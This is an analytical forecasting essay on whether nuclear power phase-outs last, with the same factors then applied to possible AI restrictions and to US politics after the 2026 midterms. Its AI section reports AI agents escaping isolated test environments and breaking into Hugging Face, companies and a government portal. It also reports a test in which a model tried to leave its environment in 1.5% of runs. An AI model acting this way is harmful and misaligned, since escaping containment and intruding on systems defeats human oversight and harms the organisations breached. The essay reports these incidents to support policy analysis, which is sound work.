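The second estimate also needs to specify whether it is about the law or the reactors, because a law can be repealed and the reactors can still close. Taiwan's voters abolished the legal closing date for its reactors in 2018, but the reactors closed on time anyway. Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025, and two more reactors still shut before the end of that year.

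### The record up to December 2026

| Restriction | The rule now | The reactors now |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2011 phase-out law | In force | All closed, the last three on 15 April 2023 |
| Belgium, 2003 phase-out law | Repealed in May 2025 | Five of seven closed, two due to run until 2035 |
| Taiwan, 2017 phase-out law | Closing date abolished in 2018; voters rejected the whole policy in November 2026 | All closed, the last in May 2025, with a restart planned |
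| Switzerland, 2017 ban on new building | In force, with a vote on lifting it in February 2027 | Existing ones may run while they are safe |
| Italy, 2011 vote against new plants | Law preparing a return passed in September 2026 | None running or authorised |
| South Korea, 2017 phase-out policy | Dropped in 2022 | Most still running |

Taiwan's reactors closed by default when their 40-year licences expired, so the government could let them close even after the deadline for closing them was abolished. In May 2025, days before the last reactor stopped, the opposition-controlled legislature changed another law to let reactors run for 60 years. The state electricity company, Taipower, submitted a plan to restart the Maanshan plant in March 2026, and the regulator finished reviewing it that September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).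 Do (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Herald Economy*, gives 2028 as the planned restart date.

On 28 November 2026, about 62% of Taiwanese voters backed ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. The 7.4 million votes in favour were 37% of the electorate, well above the required 25%. But World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the phase-out goal remains in law and that the vote does not authorise a restart.

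The Belgian government now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the five closed ones, from the French company Engie. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagree about the price and have given themselves until 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026).

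Italy's new nuclear law gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules, but it does not authorise a plant or choose a site, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The lower house approved the law in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate followed in September by 81 to 51.

Switzerland weakened its nuclear restriction before making it law. The government's 2011 plan would have closed each reactor after 50 years. The version voters approved in 2017 banned new plants but let existing ones run as long as they met safety standards, according to Federalna's *Švicarski parlament podržao ukidanje zabrane izgradnje novih nuklearnih elektrana* (2026). Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban. Left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to keep it, according to Le News' *Swiss parties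 submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), and the public will decide on 28 February 2027.

South Korea's phase-out was a government policy that a new president could drop. Yoon Suk-yeol did so after taking office in 2022, five years after Moon Jae-in adopted it.

Japan has lifted its restrictions one reactor at a time. By October 2026 it had restarted 15 of the 54 reactors it had before the accident, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an article by the website Nippon.com. The fifteenth, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, restarted in January 2026 according to the article and in February according to GPS Daily. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that the plant's owner has since delayed a second restart there because of a construction problem. The government also wants to replace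 old reactors, two to five by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s, according to industry ministry figures in Reuters' *Japan proposes rebuilding ageing nuclear plants to meet power demand* (2026).

The Hamaoka nuclear plant, which shut in May 2011 at the prime minister's request, is still closed. In September 2026 its owner withdrew an application to restart two reactors there after being found to have falsified earthquake data. The shutdown began without a legal order and has lasted more than 15 years, three times as long as South Korea's official phase-out policy.

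### The 2022 gas crisis

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European countries that relied on Russian gas faced shortages and very high prices. This was a counter-shock for nuclear policy, a later event that draws attention to the drawbacks of a restriction, much as an accident draws attention to the dangers of a technology.

Belgium offers the best evidence of how a counter-shock works, because its reactors had different closing dates when the crisis began. Doel 3 and Tihange 2 closed during the crisis, in September 2022 and January 2023. Doel 4 and Tihange 3, which were due to close at the end of 2025, got another ten years. Even with that much notice, the operator had to prepare long safety studies and stop each reactor for about three months of inspection and maintenance. The later closing dates were probably not the only reason these two were kept open, since they were also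 the youngest.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany's last three reactors were due to close in ten months. The energy crisis kept them open for an extra three and a half months. Such a crisis seems to save a plant only if it comes early enough for the owner to buy fuel, keep its staff and satisfy the regulator.

Taiwan had another counter-shock in 2026, when rising fuel prices added more than US$2 billion to Taipower's gas costs by the end of August and business groups asked the government to speed up the nuclear restart, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026). But the legislature had allowed reactors to run for longer more than a year earlier, so the higher prices probably strengthened a reversal that had already begun.

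According to earlier research reviewed by Dei and colleagues, war and oil crises are among the few outside events that can change the course of a large, established technology. Such events can push policy in either direction. The oil crises of the 1970s encouraged France to build reactors, and the gas crisis of 2022 helped persuade Belgium to keep some.

### What makes a restriction hard to undo

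A closed reactor can often restart until its owner has dismantled it. In June 2026, former managers of German nuclear plants wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that the last three to close could run again because the sites, equipment and skilled staff were still there. Vesti.az (2026), citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that the three used to produce about 32 terawatt-hours a year. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a German commentary, cites a study's estimate that a return is possible in about four years, but argues that the costs would outweigh the benefits. Former managers may be too optimistic about their old plants, and their case gets weaker as dismantling continues. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft*, the Belgian government has stopped the dismantling of all its reactors, which makes it easier to restart them later.

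A country that has dismantled its reactors can't restart them, but it can still change its policy. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and is now planning to use nuclear power again. It has to begin with new designs, though, and Zampano (2026) reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* that construction is still years away.

Compensation can help a restriction last because it gives the owners less reason to fight. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four electricity companies about €2.4 billion for losses caused by the 2011 phase-out. A government that later changes its mind has to negotiate again with owners who have already planned for closure. Belgium is having this difficulty with Engie, which had agreed to pay the state €15 billion to take over its nuclear waste liabilities. Taiwan's government owns Taipower, so it has no private owner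 to negotiate with, and the company submitted its restart plan only ten months after closing its last reactor.

A restriction also seems more likely to last when the main parties agree on it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation notes that Fukushima broadened support for Germany's phase-out among all the main parties. Taiwan's phase-out, by contrast, was mainly the DPP's project. Kuomintang governments had built all three of the island's nuclear plants, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). The Kuomintang began to undo the phase-out once it had the votes in the legislature.

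But parties change their positions. Some of the German politicians who supported the phase-out in 2011 now oppose it, and Belgium's parliament repealed its law by a large majority. Even Taiwan's DPP has softened its opposition to nuclear power. In September 2026 the Kuomintang demanded an apology from President William Lai as regulators came close to approving the restart, according to Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026). In Germany, cross-party agreement only had to last until the reactors had closed.

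The strength of a legal restriction depends on who must agree to remove it. Belgium's phase-out was an ordinary law, so a majority in parliament could repeal it. Switzerland's ban is better protected because its supporters could force a popular vote on lifting it. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* reports that the Swiss People's Party and the Radical-Liberals support lifting the ban, while the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party are against. In Italy, two referendums did not stop parliament from preparing a return to nuclear power, but opponents could still collect signatures for a third.

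We cannot tell which of these conditions matters most. Germany closed its reactors, compensated their owners and reached broad agreement among its political parties, so any of the three could explain why its phase-out has lasted.

### Does the effect of an accident wear off?

Csereklyei found that Chernobyl's effect on reactor building wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. The recent reversals seem to fit that timing. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law 14 years after Fukushima, and Italy and Taiwan voted for a return to nuclear power after 15 years. Italy had also tried to bring it back more than 20 years after Chernobyl, but Fukushima stopped that attempt.

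The gas crisis began 11 years after Fukushima, when we would expect the accident's effect to be fading, so we cannot separate the two explanations for Belgium or for Italy's latest law. But a restriction can weaken without the gas crisis, since Italy's earlier attempt, Taiwan's 2018 vote and France's 2019 decision to postpone its 50% target all came before it. Growing demand for electricity is another possible cause, and supporters of nuclear power in Taiwan, Japan and Italy point to the needs of data centres or the AI industry.

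Csereklyei also measured construction starts, and none of the recent votes in Belgium, Italy, Switzerland or Taiwan has led to one yet. By that measure, Fukushima's effect has not worn off there. It is safer to say that political opposition to nuclear power in these places has weakened after about 15 years, which may or may not lead to new reactors.

### Signs that a restriction is reversible

Before estimating how long a restriction will last, a forecaster can look for these signs:

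- The plants, staff and suppliers still exist, and dismantling has not begun or has stopped.
- The remaining closing dates are at least three years away, which leaves time to arrange an extension.
- A party that wants to lift the restriction could win the next election, and no second chamber or referendum is likely to stop it.
- The owner still wants to operate the technology, for example because it is applying for licences or has not settled its claim for compensation.
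- The substitute is imported fuel, or demand is growing faster than the substitute can.

Past nuclear restrictions give a rough starting point. Five governments outside Japan restricted nuclear power in 2011, if we include Italy's ban on new plants. All five were still broadly following that policy ten years later, although Belgium had postponed three closures. France's 2015 cap and South Korea's 2017 policy did not last ten years, so including them makes the ten-year survival rate five in seven, or 71%. After 15 years, only two of the original five, or 40%, still had restrictions in force that neither voters nor parliament had decided to replace. Those two were Germany and Switzerland, if we treat the Swiss parliament's vote as provisional until the referendum.

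These rates come from very few cases, and one gas crisis affected several of them at once. A reasonable starting estimate is perhaps a 75% chance that a restriction lasts ten years and a 40% chance that it lasts 15. If most of the signs are present, 50% and 20% seem better. If an average democracy with reactors has a 17.5% chance of announcing or speeding up a phase-out, and a 40% chance of then keeping it for 15 years, the chance that it does both is 7%.

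## Adapt the factors to artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence has not had a disaster like Chernobyl or Fukushima, so there are no past national decisions from which to calculate a base rate. The closest equivalent is a series of incidents that AI companies began to disclose in July 2026.

### The 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated.

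Other companies then reported similar incidents, which Ortutay (2026) lists in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed one case in August. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June.

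Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. In one such test, an Anthropic model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

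On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the idea within nine hours. Two weeks later OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Governments have also responded, mostly with investigations and subpoenas, which Dempsey describes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*.

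Unlike a typical reactor accident, these incidents have few visible victims, which matters for a forecast. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and the Australian portal held only aggregate data. Nobody had to leave home. The closest nuclear comparison is probably Three Mile Island, which caused no detectable harm to health but still led to stricter American rules and a Swedish referendum.

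Second, most of what the public knows comes from the companies, often late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google disclosed its three cases only after a newspaper asked. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents it disclosed in October as critical, but had taken months to find or disclose them.

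A company can therefore influence when an AI accident becomes a political event, which no reactor owner could do after a meltdown. News of the 2026 incidents also came out in stages over three months, which could keep the issue on the agenda longer than a single shock would, or make each new disclosure seem routine. A forecast question about what happens "within a year of the accident" must specify the incident and whether the year starts when it happened or when the public learned of it.

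### Three outcomes

A closed reactor is easy to recognise, but governments can restrict AI in several ways that have little in common. At least three outcomes need separate forecasts:

| Outcome | What the state does | What does not count | Is it a restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reporting | Requires developers to tell an authority about serious failures by a deadline | Voluntary disclosure | No, it is a tighter standard |
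| Licensing before release | Forbids developers to offer a frontier model without official approval | Voluntary testing, or a power to withdraw a model after release | Yes |
| Halt to frontier training | Orders developers to stop training models above a set level | A company's own pause | Yes, a moratorium |

A country can have a reporting law that covers almost no incidents. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but according to Fischer and Presta, none of the 2026 breakouts has clearly met the law's definition of one. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was one. A good forecast question would be whether a new law covers an incident like that attack, rather than whether a country has a reporting law.

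Requiring a licence before release, which sounds like reactor licensing, would have missed most of these incidents because the companies were still testing the models. Existing laws have the same problem. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes legal researchers who point out that the AI Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market. The EU's AI Office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it is unclear how far that power reaches a model nobody has released. A company can also say that it has shut down the offending model and is using another one, so the terms of a licence matter a great deal, especially whether each new version needs its own.

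A halt can mean anything from a month's pause in one country to a worldwide ban lasting decades. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the word for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophic risk. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours such a halt. They want governments to start by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. It would include ways to monitor large collections of specialised chips and control their use, and to protect trained models and research secrets from theft.

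Most of the tools needed for a global halt do not exist yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. A short national halt would need far less. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, so a government would have only a few companies and large sites to deal with. A forecaster should therefore ask about a national order that lasts at least, say, 30 days, and treat a global halt as a separate and much less likely outcome.

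### The five factors for AI

**Industrial stake.** Both makers and users of AI have a stake, and a restriction can affect them differently. A halt to training would hurt developers, chip suppliers and investors, but a hospital or a bank could keep using the models it already had. An order to withdraw released models would hurt those users immediately. It helps to estimate the two stakes separately, as with the countries that made the 737 MAX and those that only flew it.

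AI companies' position is also less predictable than that of nuclear reactor owners. Reactor owners generally defended their plants after an accident, while the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. Berkowitz suggests that this may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others set. A developer that wants to slow down, but not alone, might welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. A large AI industry is therefore likely to lower the chance of a halt in one country alone more than the chance of a halt that also applies to that country's rivals.

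The scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, is a small test of the stake factor. Around the start of January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. Indonesia blocked the service on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines within the week. All three restored access by early February, after blocks of about one to three weeks. The three countries had AI companies of their own, and Malaysia was attracting large data centres, but none had a developer of frontier models. Britain and the EU, which had more of an industry to protect, opened investigations instead.

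This is what we would expect if a country's stake in a technology matters, but it is very weak evidence. If five of roughly 190 countries have frontier developers, three countries chosen at random would include none of the five about 92% of the time. Nearly all the countries without such developers didn't block Grok either. Indonesia and Malaysia also have strict rules on sexual content and often block websites, which probably explains their speed better than the size of their AI industries. And they blocked one product with many replacements, rather than a technology.

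**Substitutes.** The substitute for a new AI model may be an older model, a narrower one built for a single task, or a person. Older models work very well as substitutes during a halt to training because they are already running. The country gives up the improvement it expected, which is harder for voters to notice than a higher electricity bill but matters a lot to investors and generals. If the restriction covers released models, people may switch to a foreign service, and the government then has to decide whether to block that too.

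The rival industry is harder to identify for AI than for nuclear power, whose rivals sold coal, gas or wind turbines. For AI, it could be the leading developers themselves, since an expensive licence would hold back smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made this accusation in September when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". A forecaster can test the accusation by checking whether the companies support rules that would cost them more than they would cost their competitors.

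**Opposition.** Nuclear power's opponents mostly shared the goal of fewer reactors, and the groups that opposed the plant at Wyhl could all occupy the same building site. AI's critics belong to several groups with little connection to one another. Some object to a data centre's use of electricity and water, some fear that AI will escape human control, and others worry about jobs, children or copyright. Stopping a data centre would satisfy its neighbours even if the developer then trained the same model elsewhere.

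Many critics also work in the industry, as the employees' statement shows. They know the technology and journalists listen to them, but they can't supply many votes. Counting everyone who dislikes something about AI would exaggerate the support for any one restriction. A demand that several groups share and a major party has adopted is better evidence of support. Kolb found that the conditions for a nuclear movement's success depend on what it asks for, and this probably applies even more strongly to AI.

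**Veto points.** A government usually can't stop people from using an AI model by closing one facility, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, and a company can serve users in one country from computers in another. Training is easier to find and stop. But in most places a developer needs no licence to train a model, so training continues unless someone acts to stop it. Veto players kept Japan's reactors shut after 2011, when restarts needed approval, but with AI they would mostly protect developers' freedom to continue.

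That makes it important to find out who can act without new legislation, and whether their power covers models in testing. The companies can also stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did, but its pause may be much shorter than the shutdown at Hamaoka, which was also voluntary. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and left that judgement to itself.

**Electoral timing** needs the least change. AI incidents are frequent, so one is more likely to come to light shortly before any given election, but it is also likely to be small. The test is still whether the parties that could win disagree about a restriction.

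### Fear of falling behind a foreign rival

Governments fear that a rival could use AI to dominate them, and this fear deserves to be a sixth factor. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. Germany could close its reactors without fearing that France would use French reactors to dominate Europe. The new factor overlaps with the military part of industrial stake, so a forecaster should not count the same fear under both.

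Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a model of such a race. It concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, will not slow the race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all human mental work. Whichever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower:

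leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the technology, π the probability that it turns out to be safe, D the damage each country suffers if it does not, I the cost of deployment, and S the follower's share of the benefits. A country deploys as soon as leading pays better than following. The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and the country deploys when:

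V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that I is 1, π is 0.5 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. A country will deploy once V passes 2. If D is 4, deployment is worth its risk to that country only when V passes 6, so between 2 and 6 it deploys at an expected loss because otherwise its rival will deploy. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces everyone that D is really 8, the region widens to between 2 and 10, but the country still deploys once V passes 2.

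A warning shot can even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival, because the worse the disaster a country imagines, the more it wants to be the one in control. If a country thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, its threshold for deploying falls from 1.2 to 0.4 as the severity of the disaster, D, rises from 4 to 8.

The algebra is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions, most importantly that the rival will deploy if you don't. The model compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which both wait and nobody suffers the damage. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can choose to cooperate before the race begins and a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that the AGI race is already under way. Whether a warning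 shot can slow it therefore depends on whether each government believes the other would also stop, and Tan assumes the other would not.

It also assumes that an accident changes beliefs about D, the size of the damage. But an accident is at least as likely to change beliefs about π, the chance of getting things right, and π does not cancel out of the equations. If the Hugging Face breach persuaded both countries that π was 0.25 rather than 0.5, they would wait until V reached 4 instead of 2, so by the model's own equations some warnings slow the race. The higher threshold would matter little if the prize were enormous compared with the cost of deployment, as many people in the industry think it is.

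The third assumption is that the winner takes everything. This may be true of AGI as Tan defines it, but not of today's market, where at least four large developers compete. If the follower got a 25% share, the threshold in the example would double from 2 to 4. At 50%, neither country would have any reason to go first.

Finally, the model treats each country as a single player with no voters. A government that releases a dangerous system may lose the next election, while the rival government faces no such penalty. Tan's equations can include a penalty that falls only on the leader. If a failure carried an extra penalty of 4 for the leader, the threshold would rise from 2 to 6. Tan has financial penalties in mind, such as money that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, but blame at home would work the same way. This is probably how domestic politics could slow a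 race when fear of disaster alone could not.

The events of 2026 do not settle the matter. OpenAI's pause came after a warning, which counts slightly against the model, but it was one company's temporary decision about training and not a country's decision about AGI. The model does suggest what to look up:

- How large is the country's lead? A leader with a year in hand can afford a pause of several months, while a country that thinks it is level or behind cannot.
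- Can it check what its rival is doing? Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint when one gets close.
- Would the restriction bind the rival as well?
- Is the country in the race at all? One without frontier developers has no lead to lose, though it may still fear losing investment.

### Starting estimates

The rival factor hardly affects the chance of required incident reporting, because filling in a form does not slow a developer down. It should lower the chance of licensing if approval would take months, and lower the chance of a halt the most.

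For a country that has frontier developers and no broad reporting law, 30% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it passes one within a year of incidents like those of 2026. Reporting rules resemble the tighter standards that often follow nuclear accidents, but they usually need legislation. The chance of mandatory licensing before release might start at about 5%, the same as for a law bringing reactor closures forward. The chance of a binding halt of at least 30 days seems closer to 1%. The 10% estimate for a temporary halt to nuclear power came from Fukushima, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. If an AI failure killed hundreds of people, 5% would be a better starting estimate for a halt, and it would be higher if the rival had also agreed to stop. All these figures are judgements, and they are less secure than the nuclear ones because no country has yet had to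 make this decision after an AI disaster.

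## Apply the factors to the United States

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Donald Trump, who opposes most regulation of AI, remains president until January 2029. The starting estimates for a country with frontier developers were 30% for passing a law within a year that requires incident reports, 5% for licensing before release and 1% for a halt to frontier training. The American figures depend mainly on what a Democratic Congress and a Republican president could both accept.

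### Industrial stake

The United States probably has more to lose from restricting AI than any other country, and the fall in share prices after the election gives a rough idea of how much. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies in that index, fell 6.4% and lost $2.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Those figures imply that the Nasdaq 100 companies had been worth about $39 trillion, though much of that has little to do with AI. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) describes AI as a big driver of the economy, which grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Many Americans also own AI shares through their pensions, so a crash would hurt voters as well as investors.

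But *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that investors feared new Democratic governors would pause the construction of data centres. They were less worried about rules for frontier models. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could threaten about 30% of the data centre capacity due to open in 2028. More than half of the Nasdaq Composite's fall since its record on 6 October also came before that day, when investors were already worried about interest rates and the returns on AI spending. Two weeks later, Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, according to the Associated Press.

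The industry's political spending is harder to interpret. Elon Musk spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to elect Republicans, and failed. But Musk has many other interests and had backed slower AI development in September, so his spending was not simply a campaign against AI rules. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, argues that technology companies fund politicians and then write the laws that govern them. If Massie is right, the industry's money will weaken laws more often than it prevents them.

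### Substitutes

A halt to training would leave existing AI models in use. If a restriction also covered those models, their newest uses would be the easiest to give up. For example, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, has urged the FAA to pause a new AI tool for managing air traffic until the agency has done more testing, and controllers presumably still know how to work without the tool.

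A company that cannot build a data centre in one state can try another or go abroad. Trump complained in September that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. The option to build elsewhere makes a state's ban less costly for the industry, but also less effective.

No large American industry clearly gains from limits on AI. Companies that test models would win customers if Congress required independent testing, but they are a small group. Two members of Congress are founding a caucus for small AI businesses, which have the most to fear from an expensive licence. Chinese developers would probably gain the most from an American halt. They have no allies in Congress, and members who oppose a halt cite those likely gains as an argument against it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a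 moratorium.

### Opposition

Americans are very worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), more than half thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% wanted safety guardrails. The 91% figure is the least useful, because a demand that almost everyone supports is probably too vague to show which law people want. A company's own safety policy, for example, could count as a guardrail.

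More than half of midterm voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*), but AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). These can both be true, since a voter can have several major factors. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it may have counted voters who wanted lower electricity bills but had no view on how OpenAI trains its models.

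Opponents come from both the left and the right. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September. In a letter to the candidates for Senate leader, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) mentions young people who cannot find a first job, families with rising energy bills and farmers worried about water. Protecting children is a natural cause for parents' groups, and protecting jobs is one for unions. Safety advocates have the most direct interest in licensing or a halt.

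The data centre campaign looks most like the early anti-nuclear movement, because local people have a particular site to oppose. It has also had the clearest electoral success. Democrats who promised to slow AI development won state offices, including the governorship of Texas.

The United States has no equivalent of the German Greens, so opponents of AI have to win over one of the two main parties. Democrats generally want stronger rules, but members of each party disagree among themselves (Touchberry, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, 2026). In June, some Democrats sought a compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping regulation (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

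The contest to lead the Senate Democrats partly substitutes for coalition bargaining. Van Hollen is challenging the current leader, Chuck Schumer, and has made AI a large part of his campaign. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) cites a count of public positions in which 16 senators back Schumer, six back Van Hollen, three oppose Schumer without naming a choice, and about 31 are undecided or unclear. Van Hollen's supporters include Sanders and Elissa Slotkin, who both want to pause advanced AI. Schumer also promises comprehensive legislation, so the result will probably affect how strict the Democrats' first bill is more than whether they write one.

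### The bills

Members of Congress had proposed at least six approaches by the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes most of them. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) describes another, Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Proposal | What it would do | Closest outcome |
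|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate, both parties) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Licensing, if release depends on the result |
| Obernolte and Trahan (House, both parties) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Tighter standards |
| Lieu and Moran (House, both parties) | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down | A power that could later produce a halt |
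| Thune and Klobuchar (Senate, both parties) | Unpublished in mid-September, but based on an earlier bill on innovation and accountability | Unclear |
| Kennedy (Senate, Republican) | Require a kill switch that the companies control | Tighter standards |
| Sanders (Senate, independent) | Ban superintelligence | A halt, depending on the definition |

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Politico published the confidential text in October, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the draft would not count as licensing. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

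None of these summaries mentions mandatory reporting of incidents like the Hugging Face breach. Several of the bills could easily include such a requirement, but a forecaster should read the final text before counting any of them as a reporting law.

Democratic leaders may also start with electricity prices or developers' liability for harm. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, cites a Reuters report that the party is preparing bills on both. A liability law could change companies' behavior more than a reporting law would, but it would not count as any of the three outcomes.

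Hickenlooper and Van Hollen have both raised the idea of banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. Such a ban would be a restriction, but companies could still train models by other means. Anyone who asks about a "halt" needs to specify whether this would count.

### Veto points

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority keeps debate going indefinitely. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to have at most 56 seats. Even if they had 56 and all agreed, they would need four Republicans to pass a bill and 11 to override a presidential veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes.

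A modest law could probably get four Republican votes. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have each proposed a bill. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, have been working on another with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Eleven Republican votes against the president's wishes would be much harder to get. The Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but the president could still veto their bill.

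Trump's position is therefore the most important one, and it has shifted:

- On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
- On 4 October Trump announced a task force on superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
- In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided the United States did not fall far behind China, as Reuters reported.
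- On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

These statements can be partly reconciled, because a president could accept light federal rules and still oppose strict ones. Several of the statements also reflect a fear of China. They give little reason to expect Trump to sign a licensing law, but he might sign a weaker one. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, sees the veto threat as an opportunity to pass light-touch regulation.

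The dispute over state laws could help or hinder such a compromise. If Congress does nothing, state rules such as California's reporting law stay in force and other states can add their own, so a president who dislikes regulation might prefer a weak national law that overrides them. For Democrats who want strict rules, that could be worse than no federal law at all. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and the Obernolte and Trahan bill has already lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because of its three-year override. The bargaining is therefore over how strict a federal law would have to be for Democrats to give up the state laws.

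Courts could also block a restriction. Mark and Scher (2025, *Governing AI R&D*) think the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Even if the protection went further, they expect courts to allow licensing with proper procedures. They see a greater obstacle in the "major questions" doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance, so it probably could not create a licensing system under an old law.

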